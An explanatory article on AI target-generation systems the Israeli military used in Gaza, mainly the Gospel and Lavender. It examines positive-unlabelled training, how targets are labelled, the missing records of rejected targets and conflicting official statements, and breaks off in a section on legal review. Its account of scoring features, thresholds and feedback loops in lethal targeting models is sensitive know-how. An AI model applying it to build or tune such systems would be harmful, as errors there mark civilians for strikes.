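# AI target generation in the Gaza war and what models learn from past targeting decisions

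## The systems and how a targeting model is trained

A target-generation system is software that proposes people, buildings or equipment as targets, which a human then accepts or rejects. Israel's military has used such software in the Gaza Strip since at least 2021, and on a much larger scale in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. That attack killed some 1,200 people in Israel. By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 people killed in the war, according to a UN update cited in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026). The military and people who have served in it disagree about how officers used the software and how much weight it carried, but they disagree less about what it is for.

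### What the three systems do

Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza, three of which are relevant here. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) generates lists of buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rates people by their suspected affiliation with Palestinian armed groups. "Where's Daddy?" tracks people the military has already marked, so that officers know when a marked man has entered his family's home. The fourth tool monitored the evacuation of northern Gaza through mobile phones.

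Of the three, Lavender has the fullest public description. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper on it in June 2026 and explained the paper for lay readers in an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). They say Lavender gives every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on the mass of data Israel holds on the territory: satellite and drone imagery, phone locations, records of who communicates with whom, video surveillance, payments and family relations. *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, first made the system public. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that in the first weeks of the war the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

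Rehak concedes that there is much less information about the Gospel, and describes it only in general terms as a system that classifies buildings by their use, from private homes to military sites. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military claimed that the Gospel helped it identify enemy combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Some accounts also say the system estimates how many civilians a strike would kill. *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, doubts this and calls it unlikely that even Israel has fielded an AI that sophisticated and autonomous. This doubt matters because most of what outsiders know about the Gospel comes from people with a reason to make it sound either impressive or monstrous.

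### From surveillance data to a strike

These programs help plan attacks but do not fire weapons. Woodcock places Lavender early in what soldiers call the kill chain, the sequence of steps that ends in an attack. Its results pass to systems for coordination and timing, and eventually into the attack schedules of aircraft, artillery or ground troops. In one such step, according to Responsible Statecraft, soldiers enter Lavender's output into "Where's Daddy?". Fire Factory may be used later still, since it is thought to allocate targets to particular jets and drones, according to Project Ploughshares' *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond*.

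People are involved between the model's score and the strike, but their role is disputed. An Israeli military source gave the official version in JNS's *'No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm'*. Analysts compile information from intercepted communications, human informants and other sources. A separate intelligence officer, who is not an analyst, verifies it and decides whether to pass the case on. The military uses "incrimination" to mean establishing that a person is a militant who may be attacked. Planners who were not involved in the intelligence work then design the strike, legal advisers review both the intelligence and the plan, and an operational commander approves it, rejects it or sends it back. The commander may still reconsider after approval if new information arrives. According to the source, Lavender is a database that helps analysts cross-reference their sources,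 and being listed in it does not make someone a target.

Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, similarly describe the tools as only "a very preliminary" part of the process, in a passage discussed in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). The officers Abraham interviewed described a much shorter process. They said that early in the war, officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and no duty to examine the underlying raw intelligence. One reported spending about 20 seconds on each name.

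Both descriptions may be partly true. The military has objected that intelligence personnel see only the first stages of the process. That is a fair point about the limits of their testimony, but it does not answer what they say about the stage they did see. If nobody properly checked the identification at the start, the planner, the lawyer and the commander may each have done careful work on the wrong man.

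### From May 2021 to autumn 2026

Israeli officials first advertised their use of these methods after the 11-day war in Gaza in May 2021, which they called their "first AI war" (*Guardian*, quoted by OODA Loop). *The Human-Machine Team*, a book published in English the same year under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S.", called for a machine that could produce thousands of potential targets during a war and complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Abraham identified the writer as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's elite intelligence unit.

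In October 2023 that bottleneck became a political matter. Ben Daniel retells an exchange that the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth* later published. About two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then the chief of staff, told ministers that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November, 35 days into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, roughly 430 a day and more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. The shortage had therefore ended, but the army's total does not separate out the targets that software first proposed.

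The first detailed reports on the Gospel in this war came out that same month. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that the system generated targets "almost automatically", and The Conversation repeats a former intelligence officer's description of it as "a mass assassination factory". Abraham's report on Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" came out on 3 April 2024 in +972 and its sister publication Local Call.

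A documentary brought attention back to the subject in the autumn of 2026. Abraham and Rachel Szor interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, on Tel Aviv rooftops at night, as they explain in +972 Magazine's *'NAZA'* (2026), whose title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The film premiered at the Venice festival on 10 September and won a special jury prize. The military rejected its claims the next day and issued a 10-page reply on 1 October. Fabian's *'Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous'* quotes the reply's central sentence on software, that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike in the IDF" (the Israel Defense Forces). That would still be true if software proposed a great many targets and officers selected from them.

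### How a model learns from examples

Most of the dispute concerns what officers did with the output. Where the output came from gets less attention, and explaining it requires a few terms from machine learning, which a spam filter can illustrate.

To build a spam filter, people collect old messages, each marked "spam" or "not spam", instead of writing rules for what spam looks like. A program then searches for combinations of traits, such as certain words, an unfamiliar sender or a link, that appear more often with one answer than the other. The traits are called features, and the answer attached to each message is its label. A message labelled "spam" is a positive example, because spam is the class the filter is meant to find, and a message labelled "not spam" is a negative example. Messages that nobody has marked are unlabelled.

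The trained filter gives each new message a score, and a person chooses the threshold above which messages go into the spam folder. Suppose a mailbox holds 1,000 new messages, of which 100 are spam. With the threshold at 80, the filter flags 60 messages, 54 of them spam. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, is 90%, but precision doesn't count the 46 spam messages it missed. The owner of the mailbox then grows impatient and lowers the threshold to 50, without changing the model. The filter now flags 150 messages, 90 of them spam. It misses only ten spam messages, but its precision falls to 60%, and the number of ordinary messages in the spam folder rises from six to 60.

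The figure most often quoted about Lavender is of this kind. Intelligence officers said that a check on a random sample had found the system 90% accurate, after which the military approved its extensive use, according to Ynetnews. If the checkers drew their sample from the people Lavender had flagged, which is the natural reading, then the 90% is a precision. Applied to a list of 37,000 names it would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. Even that sum assumes that the threshold stayed where it was when the checkers took the sample, and that their own judgement of who was a militant was right. (Precision in this sense also has nothing to do with precision bombing. A bomb can hit exactly the house its crew aimed at when the name attached to the house is wrong.)

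Spam filters have the advantage that users can correct their mistakes. When a filter flags a legitimate email, the recipient can click "not spam", and that click becomes a negative example. If the mail company stored every report of spam but threw away every "not spam" click, its engineers would have a small pile of known spam and a huge pile of unsorted mail, mostly ordinary but with some spam in it.

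In positive-unlabelled learning, engineers train a classifier from positive and unlabelled examples, with no confirmed negatives. According to Rehak, Lavender works this way. The program measures how closely everyone else's data resembles that of a few confirmed militants, and the military converts that similarity into a score from 1 to 100. The method is respectable and can work well, for instance when the known cases are typical of the unknown ones. But a score of 90 does not mean that a man has a 90% chance of being a militant. To convert scores into probabilities, the engineers need to know or guess how common militants are among the unlabelled people, and they cannot determine that from the training data alone.

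### Three meanings of a positive

The labels used to train a spam filter have a fairly clear meaning, but a "yes" in a targeting model's training data could mean at least three different things, which public discussion tends to conflate.

The label might record that a person belongs to an armed group, a claim whose truth doesn't depend on what anyone decides to do about it. Public accounts of Lavender describe this kind of label. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* quotes a +972 passage in which the positive examples are "known Hamas and [Palestinian Islamic Jihad] operatives", and the program looks for their characteristics in the general population.

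Alternatively, the label might record that an analyst judged a case to be a target. Public sources point to this for the Gospel. RUSI reports that the Israeli military's stated goal is a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and a human analyst's, which makes the analyst's judgement the right answer by definition. This goal doesn't establish how the training data were labelled, but retired US officers wrote in 2021 that the Israeli military had not kept the targets its analysts rejected, so its algorithms lacked examples of non-targets. That complaint makes sense only if analysts' judgements were serving as labels.

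The label might instead record that a commander approved a strike. Public accounts of Israel's systems do not describe this kind of training, but it is a plausible inference, because approvals leave records and engineers like to retrain their models on recent records. The hurried approvals of 2023 may therefore have become training examples for later versions. Engineers call it a feedback loop when a model's outputs, once accepted, become its later training data. Nobody outside the military can check whether this happened.

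The engineers' choice among these standards affects how each case is labelled. A member of Hamas's military wing who is asleep in a building with four other families is a positive by the standard of membership, and an analyst may well call him a target too. If a commander then refuses the strike because of the number of people in the building, the man becomes a negative, but only by the standard of approved strikes. A man who merely has his militant cousin's old phone is a negative for membership, and also for the analyst's judgement when a careful analyst throws the case out. No commander ever hears of him, so a file of commanders' decisions contains nothing about him.

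These two refusals provide different information for training a model, and recording both simply as "no" would lose that difference. If the commander's refusal were used as a negative example in a model that predicts militant membership, it would label a real militant as a civilian. The military's source told JNS that information arriving late in the process is "not known and not exposed to someone in the beginning of the chain". If that is so, the analysts may never learn that a strike did not happen, or why, and a model built from their files will lack that information too unless someone reports it back to them.

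Restraint here means any decision not to strike, whether because the target is doubtful, the civilian cost is too high or the strike is unnecessary. Officers on both sides of the dispute agree that such decisions are part of their job. A strike leaves a target number, an approval and a crater, all of which can be recorded in a database. If nobody records the decisions not to strike, a model trained on that database can't learn from them.

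## What the Israeli military and its officers have said in public

Before the war, Israeli officers talked in public about training this kind of model, and more openly than the military has done since. In February 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, named in the press only as Colonel Yoav, gave a lecture at an AI conference at Tel Aviv University. He wanted to show what his unit had achieved in Gaza in May 2021, so he had reason to exaggerate the software's part in the fighting, while the spokesmen who answered questions about Lavender a year later had reason to minimise it. The points on which they agree are therefore stronger evidence than either account alone.

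### Colonel Yoav's lecture

The colonel described a system that finds "dangerous people based on the input of a list of previously incriminated people", according to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*. The people on that list are the positive examples, so the model learns from analysts' past conclusions, including their mistakes.

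The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* quotes his summary of the next steps. The unit takes "original subgroups", which might be the known members of one rocket squad, and identifies their close circle of personal connections. It calculates relevant features for the people it is comparing, ranks the results and determines thresholds. It uses intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm, then uses classified digital platforms to locate the targets.

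A made-up case shows how much depends on the early steps. Suppose the unit starts with 20 known squad members, each in regular contact with 40 people. If none of those contacts overlap, the system compares only those 800 people. Most will probably be brothers, neighbours, customers and old schoolfriends, and the features have to distinguish them from undiscovered squad members. The system then ranks all 800, so there will be a top 50 even if only three squad members are left to find. The threshold determines whether analysts receive ten names or a hundred. Press reports of the lecture give no value for the threshold and no rule for setting it.

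(Rehak's description of Lavender, in which every person in Gaza gets a score, is broader than this. Either the colonel was talking about a different or earlier tool, or he simplified.)

He also named the technique, positive-unlabelled learning. Because he ran the centre that built the tool, he is the best source for the claim that Israeli military intelligence has used this method on people. The name implies that the training he described began with a list of people whom analysts had incriminated and used no matching list of people they had cleared. He did not say whether analysts had kept a list of cleared people that the engineers left out.

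People whom analysts clear could enter the training data at the feedback step. Suppose an analyst opens the file of a highly ranked man, finds that he is the squad leader's barber, and closes it. If the analyst records this confirmed negative and the engineers train on it, the model gets an example of someone who looked like a militant but was not one, which is the most useful kind of negative. If he passes on only the names he believes in, the feedback contains only approvals. The colonel's phrase could describe either arrangement, and he did not say that the feedback included rejections.

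Even so, the phrase is weak evidence against a criticism in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, which found no indication of any process for correcting the model during operational use. It is a single clause in a conference lecture about a war two years earlier, with no account of what the officers typed in or how soon it changed anything.

He also said the unit had updated its systems 150 times in the ten days of the operation. This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because he gave the figure while explaining that the platforms "go crazy with a lot of edge cases during wartime", which made them hard to keep running. Most of the updates may have been software repairs. Some may have changed the model's behaviour, and some of those changes may have followed from an analyst's verdict, but the figure doesn't show how many.

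The colonel said the new methods had helped produce 200 new targets and had found at least two Hamas commanders, one from a missile squad and one from an anti-tank unit. He also said the system did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks, according to Israel Defense, or at times "almost a year", according to the Jerusalem Post. The reports contain no error rate.

They also differ on what the system was for. Ynet reported that it had picked out the leaders of rocket units "from a large pool of known militants". If so, the military already considered everyone in the pool a militant, and the typical error would be to mistake a foot soldier for a commander. In Israel Defense's account, the system finds people whom nobody had incriminated, so the typical error would be to mistake a civilian for a militant. This account better fits the steps the colonel described, because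 they start with a known group and move out to its contacts. The unit may have used the tool for both jobs.

### Yossi Sariel's "targets machine"

The 2021 book by "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom the press has since named as Yossi Sariel, covers the ideas behind the lecture at greater length. He wrote it during a year of study at the National Defense University in Washington. The book is a personal argument about where intelligence agencies ought to go and does not specify any Israeli system. It is useful here because it shows what Sariel, who went on to command Unit 8200, wanted.

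*The Human-Machine Team*, which Sariel wrote as Y.S (2021), opens with the October 2018 attack on a Pittsburgh synagogue, in which Robert Bowers murdered 11 people. Bowers was on no watch list. Sariel imagines a system that would have raised the alarm in time by combining an unfamiliar mobile phone on the premises, a camera that recognised Bowers in the car park, his firearms licence, and his posts about Jews and migrants. But Sariel picked these signals after he knew who the killer was. In telling the story, he does not ask how many licensed gun owners with hateful posts never attack anyone, and that number determines how often such an alarm would be false.

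Sariel describes the "targets machine" in a chapter on a future war with Hezbollah, the armed movement in Lebanon. He asks the reader to imagine 80,000 relevant targets before the fighting starts and 1,500 new ones each day of the war. "Humans are the bottleneck", he writes, because thousands of investigators would need years to prepare 80,000 targets, and within weeks or months the military could no longer tell which were still relevant. He argues that a machine drawing on all the data and sensors in the field could keep up.

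He treats finding targets and approving them as one bottleneck, but they are rather different. Nobody benefits when an analyst has to spend a week searching phone records for a rocket launcher, but the day he then spends deciding whether the building he has found really contains one is needed to check the target. A machine can take over the search and leave the check as slow as it was, in which case the targets it finds will wait for the analyst to check them.

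Sariel does not want indiscriminate fire. By "targets in context" he means that the military would also know whether enemy fighters were manning a launcher at a given moment, and whether it could strike without harming civilians. He wants the machine to help the military hold fire until the right time. He insists that these are "mutual decisions" of human and machine, because a machine has no ethics and does not understand context.

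Sariel compares this partnership to *havruta*, the Jewish practice of studying texts in pairs. He retells a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Yohanan loses his study partner, Reish Lakish, who answered every new idea with 24 reasons why it was wrong. The clever student who replaces him offers 24 reasons why the rabbi is right, and the rabbi says he wants to die because no new knowledge can come of it. Sariel tells the story in praise of teamwork, but it is also a good argument for recording analysts' rejections. An analyst who agrees with every suggestion is like the second study partner, and so is one whose objections never reach the people training the model. Sariel does not explain in that passage how the model would learn from an analyst's objections.

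The features he proposed for the targets machine later drew the most attention. Abraham's 2024 investigation of Lavender reported several of the book's examples: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing mobile phones every few months, and changing addresses frequently. Great Reporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* reports that Human Rights Watch found similar signals in Israeli military publications but cautioned that the exact inputs to Lavender were not fully accessible. Great Reporter adds that people in a devastated territory change phones, borrow a relative's handset and move house to survive. A feature that distinguished militants fairly well in 2021 could therefore have described much of the population by the end of 2023. Engineers could correct for that by training on recent examples of displaced civilians, provided someone had labelled them as civilians.

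### Fifty targets a year, a hundred a day

The best-known figures on AI target generation come from Aviv Kochavi, who had recently retired as chief of staff. He gave an interview on 30 June 2023, which The Jewish Press (2024) later quoted. In Ynet's *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, he recalled that the military used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year. In the May 2021 war, he said, "this machine created 100 targets in a single day", and the military attacked half of them.

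Great Reporter annualises the second figure and calculates an increase of 72,900%, or 730 times as many targets. It rightly warns that the comparison concerns the production of targets and does not document an equal increase in airstrikes. Annualising is also a problem because the war lasted 11 days, so the calculation compares the busiest days of a war with an average year before the new unit existed. In wartime, fighters leave their homes, use their radios and fire rockets, so any intelligence service would find more of them.

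The word "machine" is also misleading, because Kochavi used it for the Targeting Directorate, a unit of hundreds of officers and soldiers who work with AI. If several hundred people produced 100 targets a day, they averaged less than one each. That ratio would have left time for careful checking in 2021, but it doesn't prove that any took place, and we can't infer anything from it about the far larger operation of 2023.

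Kochavi had made a much more modest comparison only months earlier. In November 2022 he told a conference that the number of targets the military used to identify in a year now took "a month or two, depending on the arena", according to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’*, which is six to twelve times faster. The two claims may be compatible if he meant all of Israel's fronts then and only Gaza at war in the later interview. But the gap between a factor of 12 and the later factor of 730 shows that neither number is a good measure of the software's contribution. More staff, more enemy activity and a looser definition of "target" would also raise the count.

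Kochavi's figures also do not match the colonel's. A hundred targets a day for 11 days would make 1,100, more than five times the 200 that Colonel Yoav claimed for his unit's tools. The simplest explanation is that Kochavi was counting the whole directorate's output, most of it presumably buildings and launch sites, while the colonel was counting only the targets his own centre had helped to find.

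By Kochavi's account, the military did not attack half of the targets, which comes to 50 in a single day. He did not say what became of them. Commanders may have expected too much harm to civilians, the intelligence may have been out of date, or the air force may have run out of time. What a model could learn from a decision not to strike depends on the reason, so a database that recorded the reason for each of the 50 would be valuable for training.

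Reports from the first weeks of the war in 2023 contain the same ambiguity. Ynet's *Seek and destroy* reported that Military Intelligence had identified more than 12,000 targets in Gaza and tripled its target bank. Business Insider reported that 12,000 targets had been struck and thousands more identified. Any estimate of how many suggestions people turned down depends on which reading is correct.

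### From "produce targets" to "merely tools"

At that stage the military was still publicly promoting its software. In a press release of 2 November 2023, quoted in Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"*, it said the Gospel allowed the use of automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". It said the system automatically extracts updated intelligence and gives the researcher a recommendation. The stated goal was a "complete match" with the human analyst.

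If an analyst examines a building without seeing the machine's recommendation and reaches the same answer, the agreement is some evidence that the machine reproduces his judgement. If he sees the recommendation first and accepts it, the agreement may show only that he trusts the machine. The press release describes the second case, in which the researcher receives a recommendation. A rising rate of agreement would then look like progress even if the model was no better and the analysts had become less critical.

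According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF has hit 15,000 targets in Gaza since start of war*, the army attributed part of its success to an AI target bank that constantly found new targets and "almost automatically" distributed them to the front. In December, OPB carried a report by the US broadcaster NPR that paraphrased the military as saying it used AI to select many of its targets in real time.

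The military's tone changed on 3 April 2024, the day Abraham published his report on Lavender. The Washington Times (2024) quoted a statement from the military's website that day. In the full text, which the IDF had sent to the *Guardian*, the military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. It also said analysts had to examine each case independently. UPI (2024) reported that four days later a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets.

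Parts of this are consistent with the lecture. A ranked list is not a list of confirmed operatives, and the colonel also described human involvement when he spoke of officers who gave feedback on the results. The denial of prediction is much harder to reconcile with what he said. A program that takes known militants, compares other people with them, ranks those people and applies a threshold is predicting who else is a militant, in the ordinary technical sense.

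The colonel never said his tool was Lavender, and Israel Defense described it as a new system alongside the Gospel and another called the Alchemist. If it was a separate tool, his account is compatible with the military's remark about a database. It would still appear to conflict with the denial of prediction, which the military made about itself as a whole. The tool might have gone out of use between May 2021 and April 2024, but the statement doesn't suggest that. Otherwise, the two accounts are consistent only if the statement's verbs are read narrowly, so that only an analyst "identifies" anyone and software just brings him material. The military may sincerely use the words that way, but a reader who didn't know the convention would conclude that no such ranking existed.

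The military changed its wording after the lecture came back into the news that spring. In a public explanation issued on 18 June, the IDF (2024) rejects the claims that the Gospel and Lavender "autonomously select strike targets" and that it uses them in breach of international law. It does not repeat its earlier flat denial that any system tries to predict who is a terrorist. (The military last updated the page on 19 October 2026, so some of the present wording may be later than June 2024.) The colonel's account does not contradict the denial of autonomy, which is much easier to defend than the earlier denial.

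The June explanation is also the most informative of the official texts. In it, the military says the Gospel fuses data from separate datasets and suggests that the analyst look at certain physical objects "with greater potential of a military affiliation". This wording implies a comparison of likelihoods, even without the word "predict". According to the military, an analyst then checks the suggestion and an intelligence officer approves it. The military again describes Lavender as a database of information about operatives, and says a listing in it "cannot be solely relied upon" to mark a man as someone soldiers may attack.

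Because the military says "solely", an analyst could rely on Lavender for nearly everything, add one thin confirmation and still comply. If the database holds information about operatives, then some person or program decided that the people in it belonged there. The military says that officers regularly update the database and verify its data, which concerns the quality of the entries, but it does not say how people are selected for inclusion.

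In the June text, the military says its tools draw on existing intelligence that analysts have previously "gathered, assessed, and categorized". In both this account and the colonel's, which describes a list of previously incriminated people, the software builds on analysts' earlier judgements. Those judgements would give a model the negative examples it needs to learn from if the categories include "examined and found to be civilian", but not if analysts categorise only what they consider hostile. The text mentions no such civilian category, though a public statement of this kind would be unlikely to include that detail.

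The text also seems to conflict with Kochavi's boast of a machine that translated data into "actionable targets". In June the military denied that its tools could "select or generate targets on their own". Both statements can be true, because Kochavi's machine included hundreds of people. Sariel's "mutual decisions" are harder to reconcile with the military's rules, which, as it describes them, require a human analyst to make every identification and do not provide for decisions shared with a program.

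The military has since maintained this position. In December 2024 it also told the *Washington Post* that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate. The statement, which NZ Herald reprinted, included no measurements to support the comparison. In the questions and answers on its June page, the military repeats that the Gospel and Lavender only help analysts find information that "warrants further examination".

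### Rules and practice

Officials boasting about the software and officials issuing denials gave compatible descriptions of its design. In both, the software goes through more data than people can read, starts from what analysts have already concluded, and presents candidate targets to a human who is supposed to judge them. Because these officials had opposite motives, it is reasonable to accept the description. Sariel and Kochavi also made clear that they wanted many more targets, much faster, and regarded the old pace as a weakness.

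The officers Abraham interviewed accept that a human approved each name, but they dispute how much he checked. A written procedure cannot settle that. Even if the Intelligence Directorate's standing orders require an independent examination of every suggestion, an analyst in November 2023 may have had two hundred suggestions to review and a superior asking for more. To know whether he followed the orders, one would need to know how many suggestions he received, how long he spent on each and what share he rejected. The military has not given these figures in its statements on the Gospel and Lavender, and it has not said whether anyone kept the rejected suggestions.

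## The 2021 report that rejected targets were not kept

In October 2021 a group of retired American officers reported that the Israeli military had not kept records of the targets its analysts rejected. The claim appears in two sentences on page 31 of their 56-page report, which is the only document found that states it directly. NPR's better-known account from December 2023 draws on the same report.

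### A friendly source

JINSA's *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021) carries the names of twelve retired officers. Eleven were generals or admirals, and the twelfth, Geoffrey Corn, was an army specialist in the law of war. JINSA, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel. It commissioned the officers to travel to Israel and study the 11-day war of May 2021, and its staff contributed to the text. JINSA calls the project independent and says it takes no money from outside the United States.

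The officers agreed that Israel's operations had complied with the law of armed conflict, and that some of its precautions went beyond those in American operations they had taken part in. Their evidence came largely from the Israeli side. They describe dozens of hours of conversation and questioning with the IDF, and many of their endnotes cite only a briefing from the trip. They also spoke to UN officials, and they asked to interview Palestinian security officials but could not because of the pandemic.

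All this is a reason to be cautious about their legal verdict, but it makes the remark about missing records more credible. Officers who admired the technology had no motive to invent a flaw in it, and they most likely heard about the flaw from the people who ran the system. In 2021 it would have sounded like a minor early problem in a new programme, which is probably why someone mentioned it to visitors at all.

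Because the claim is so mild, nobody may have checked its wording carefully. The two sentences have no endnote, but a passage two pages later about the military's new central database cites the trip briefing, so the claim probably came from an Israeli source too, though this is undocumented. Two of the officers had held senior intelligence posts, Robert Ashley as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency and Karen Gibson as a deputy director for national intelligence, but the task force list includes no machine-learning specialist. If a briefer told the officers that the old rejections were no use for training, they could have written down that the rejections no longer existed.

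They did not treat the gap as important either. It doesn't appear in their executive summary or their lessons for American forces, and their chapter on Israel's remaining weaknesses covers rockets, mortars and drones instead.

### What the passage describes

The passage comes in a section praising how quickly Israel produced targets. The officers write that drones, F-35 aircraft, seismic monitors along the border and other sensors had collected billions of pieces of intelligence on Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad over several years. Machine learning then picked out the patterns of likely targets, "such as command and control infrastructure or rocket launchers". Analysts working with the software in "man-machine teams" reviewed the candidates, and the results went into folders prepared before the war.

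JINSA calls what followed a "virtuous cycle". As the algorithms found patterns in the existing data, they became faster and better at detecting similar patterns in new sensor data, "and thus more targets". The officers treat the growing number of targets as a sign of improving skill, but the software could also have begun to flag weaker cases. Suppose it proposes 100 sites one month and analysts accept 80. The next month it proposes 300 and they accept 160. A file of accepted targets would show only that output had doubled. The share analysts accepted fell from 80% to 53%, but calculating that requires a record of the rejected sites, 20 in the first month and 140 in the second. Rejections are therefore useful for supervising a system as well as for training it.

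The officers write that the military "lacks data with which to train its algorithms on what is not a target" because nobody had preserved the "historical records of rejected targets". They define these as intelligence that human analysts examined and judged not to be a target.

A record of rejected targets might include cases like one described in *Targeting Tomorrow*, an article from AFCEA, an American association for military communications and intelligence. Gary Beckett, a retired F-15 pilot who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, recalls watching a person with something over their shoulder and finding it hard to tell whether it was a rocket-propelled grenade or a farming tool. An analyst who decided that the footage showed a farming tool would be making the kind of judgement that JINSA reports was not kept. In the same article, Steven Rogers, a scientist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory,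 says that AI is very good at things it has enough examples of.

On the next page the officers mention a "positive feedback loop", in which recordings of the fighting led to new targets. Aircraft, drones and tanks already in combat recorded how Hamas units moved and reacted, and this gave the military several hundred new targets in a matter of days, a job that could once have taken a year. If a strike on a launch site sent its crew running to a nearby building, a drone could film them and the building could become a candidate target. Neighbours running from the same explosion would appear in the same film. The officers do not say that engineers retrained any model on the results, so the phrase is not evidence that the model was training on its own accepted suggestions.

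### The missing name, and NPR's version

The officers attribute the limitation to "this system", but neither their text nor their endnotes name the Gospel or Lavender. The phrase most naturally refers to the arrangement they have just described, in which software and analysts together look for command posts and launchers. That resembles the Gospel more than Lavender, since the examples are places and equipment. But the military had several new programs in use that May. IEMed (2025), a yearbook on Mediterranean affairs, dates the first combat use of Fire Factory, the strike-planning program, to the same operations.

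Commentators are loose about which programs they credit with the 200 targets. Colonel Yoav claimed 200 for his own centre's tools, while an NPR report carried by OPB credits the Gospel with roughly 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in that war. NPR may be using "the Gospel" to mean a whole family of programs.

NPR also links the missing records to the Gospel. It says JINSA documented one of the system's first trials, and reports that the software had plenty of data on what was a target but lacked data on what analysts had decided was not. As a result, NPR says, "the system's training had been biased". The officers' text does not draw that conclusion, and uses the word "bias" only for hostility towards Israel. NPR's inference is reasonable, since a model trained on only one kind of answer will tend to be skewed towards it, but the degree of skew depends on what the engineers used in place of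 the missing cases.

The two accounts also differ slightly in their verbs. NPR reported that the military "hadn't collected" the discarded data, which suggests that nobody gathered rejections for training. The officers wrote that the records "were not preserved", which suggests that they existed and were later lost. Some might still be recoverable if analysts wrote up their reasons and the files were lost when the military moved its data from older systems into the central database, but not if analysts dismissed targets without recording anything.

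NPR's source, Blaise Misztal, may have known more than the published report contains. Misztal, JINSA's vice president for policy, is listed first among the 2021 report's staff, and he spoke to NPR about the Gospel by name. On the missing data, he said only that two years had passed and that it was something that, "hopefully, they've been able to rectify". He would presumably have said so if he had known that the military had fixed the problem. NPR also quotes Ashley on the speed that AI gives commanders, without mentioning that he sat on the task force. The military did not respond directly to NPR's questions about the Gospel. The article therefore makes the 2021 claim clearer and better known but does not independently confirm it.

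### What the two sentences leave open

JINSA gives no reasons for the rejections. An analyst might have turned down a building because the evidence that Hamas used it was thin, or because Hamas used it only as a welfare office. The officers' definition fits both cases. It does not fit as well when a commander refuses to strike a real command post because of the civilians around it. Elsewhere the officers describe several points at which such a refusal could occur. Lawyers at Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for Gaza, check a target's legality during planning. Air force lawyers may examine the method of attack, and the chief of staff personally approves the most sensitive targets, such as civilian towers. The officers add that concern about civilians often led commanders to change the weapon or the tactics. A database that recorded only "yes" or "no" would therefore list some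 of these modified strikes as plain approvals. The two sentences do not cover any of these later decisions.

The officers also do not say how many candidates analysts rejected. They report that Israel destroyed or damaged more than 1,500 military targets in the war. If analysts had accepted nine of every ten candidates to arrive at 1,500 targets, they would have thrown away about 170 examples of non-targets. If they had accepted one in ten, they would have thrown away 13,500. Losing 170 examples would have been a nuisance to the engineers, but losing 13,500 would have deprived them of most of what the analysts knew about distinguishing launchers from lorries.

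The JINSA passage does not support claims about Lavender, because it concerns sites and equipment and does not show that the military also discarded the files of people whom its analysts had cleared. Colonel Yoav's lecture makes a similar gap plausible for Lavender, but it is separate evidence. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military uses its digital tools.

The military may have begun to keep rejections after 2021. The officers wrote that it had met this limitation "thus far", which implies that people inside the military already knew about it. Recording new rejections takes only a database field and an instruction to fill it in, so it would be surprising if engineers who had noticed the gap left it alone for two years. But they could not have recreated the older decisions without asking analysts to examine the old intelligence again. By October 2023 they would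 have had at most two years of new rejections, mostly from a period when analysts were working at peacetime speed.

The later evidence does not settle this. RUSI's doubts about correction during use and the colonel's remark about feedback both leave open whether rejections reached the engineers. In the *Washington Post* report that NZ Herald reprinted, two former senior military leaders described an internal audit that found some programs for processing Arabic failed to interpret key slang words and phrases. To catch such a mistake, an auditor has to compare the program's output with a correct reading, so the military had at least some corrected examples for its language software. This shows that the military could produce such examples, but not whether it did so for targets.

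According to The Jerusalem Post, the Association for Civil Rights in Israel filed a freedom-of-information request with the legal division of the IDF Spokesperson, asking for more transparency about AI in targeting, particularly the Gospel. No source found reports an answer or says whether the military now keeps rejected targets. The military has put much effort since 2023 into explaining its safeguards, so it would have had good reason to announce such a change. Its silence is only weak evidence that it hasn't made one, because armies seldom publish the contents of their training data.

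### Refusals by lawyers and commanders

Tal Mimran, one of the two Israeli academics who called the tools a preliminary step, served as a reservist advising the head of Southern Command on operational law. Mimran and Dahan (2024) write in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* that once an intelligence officer accepts a proposed target, the decision goes to a "target room". There, legal and operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers revise the target, then approve it or, "at times, reject" it.

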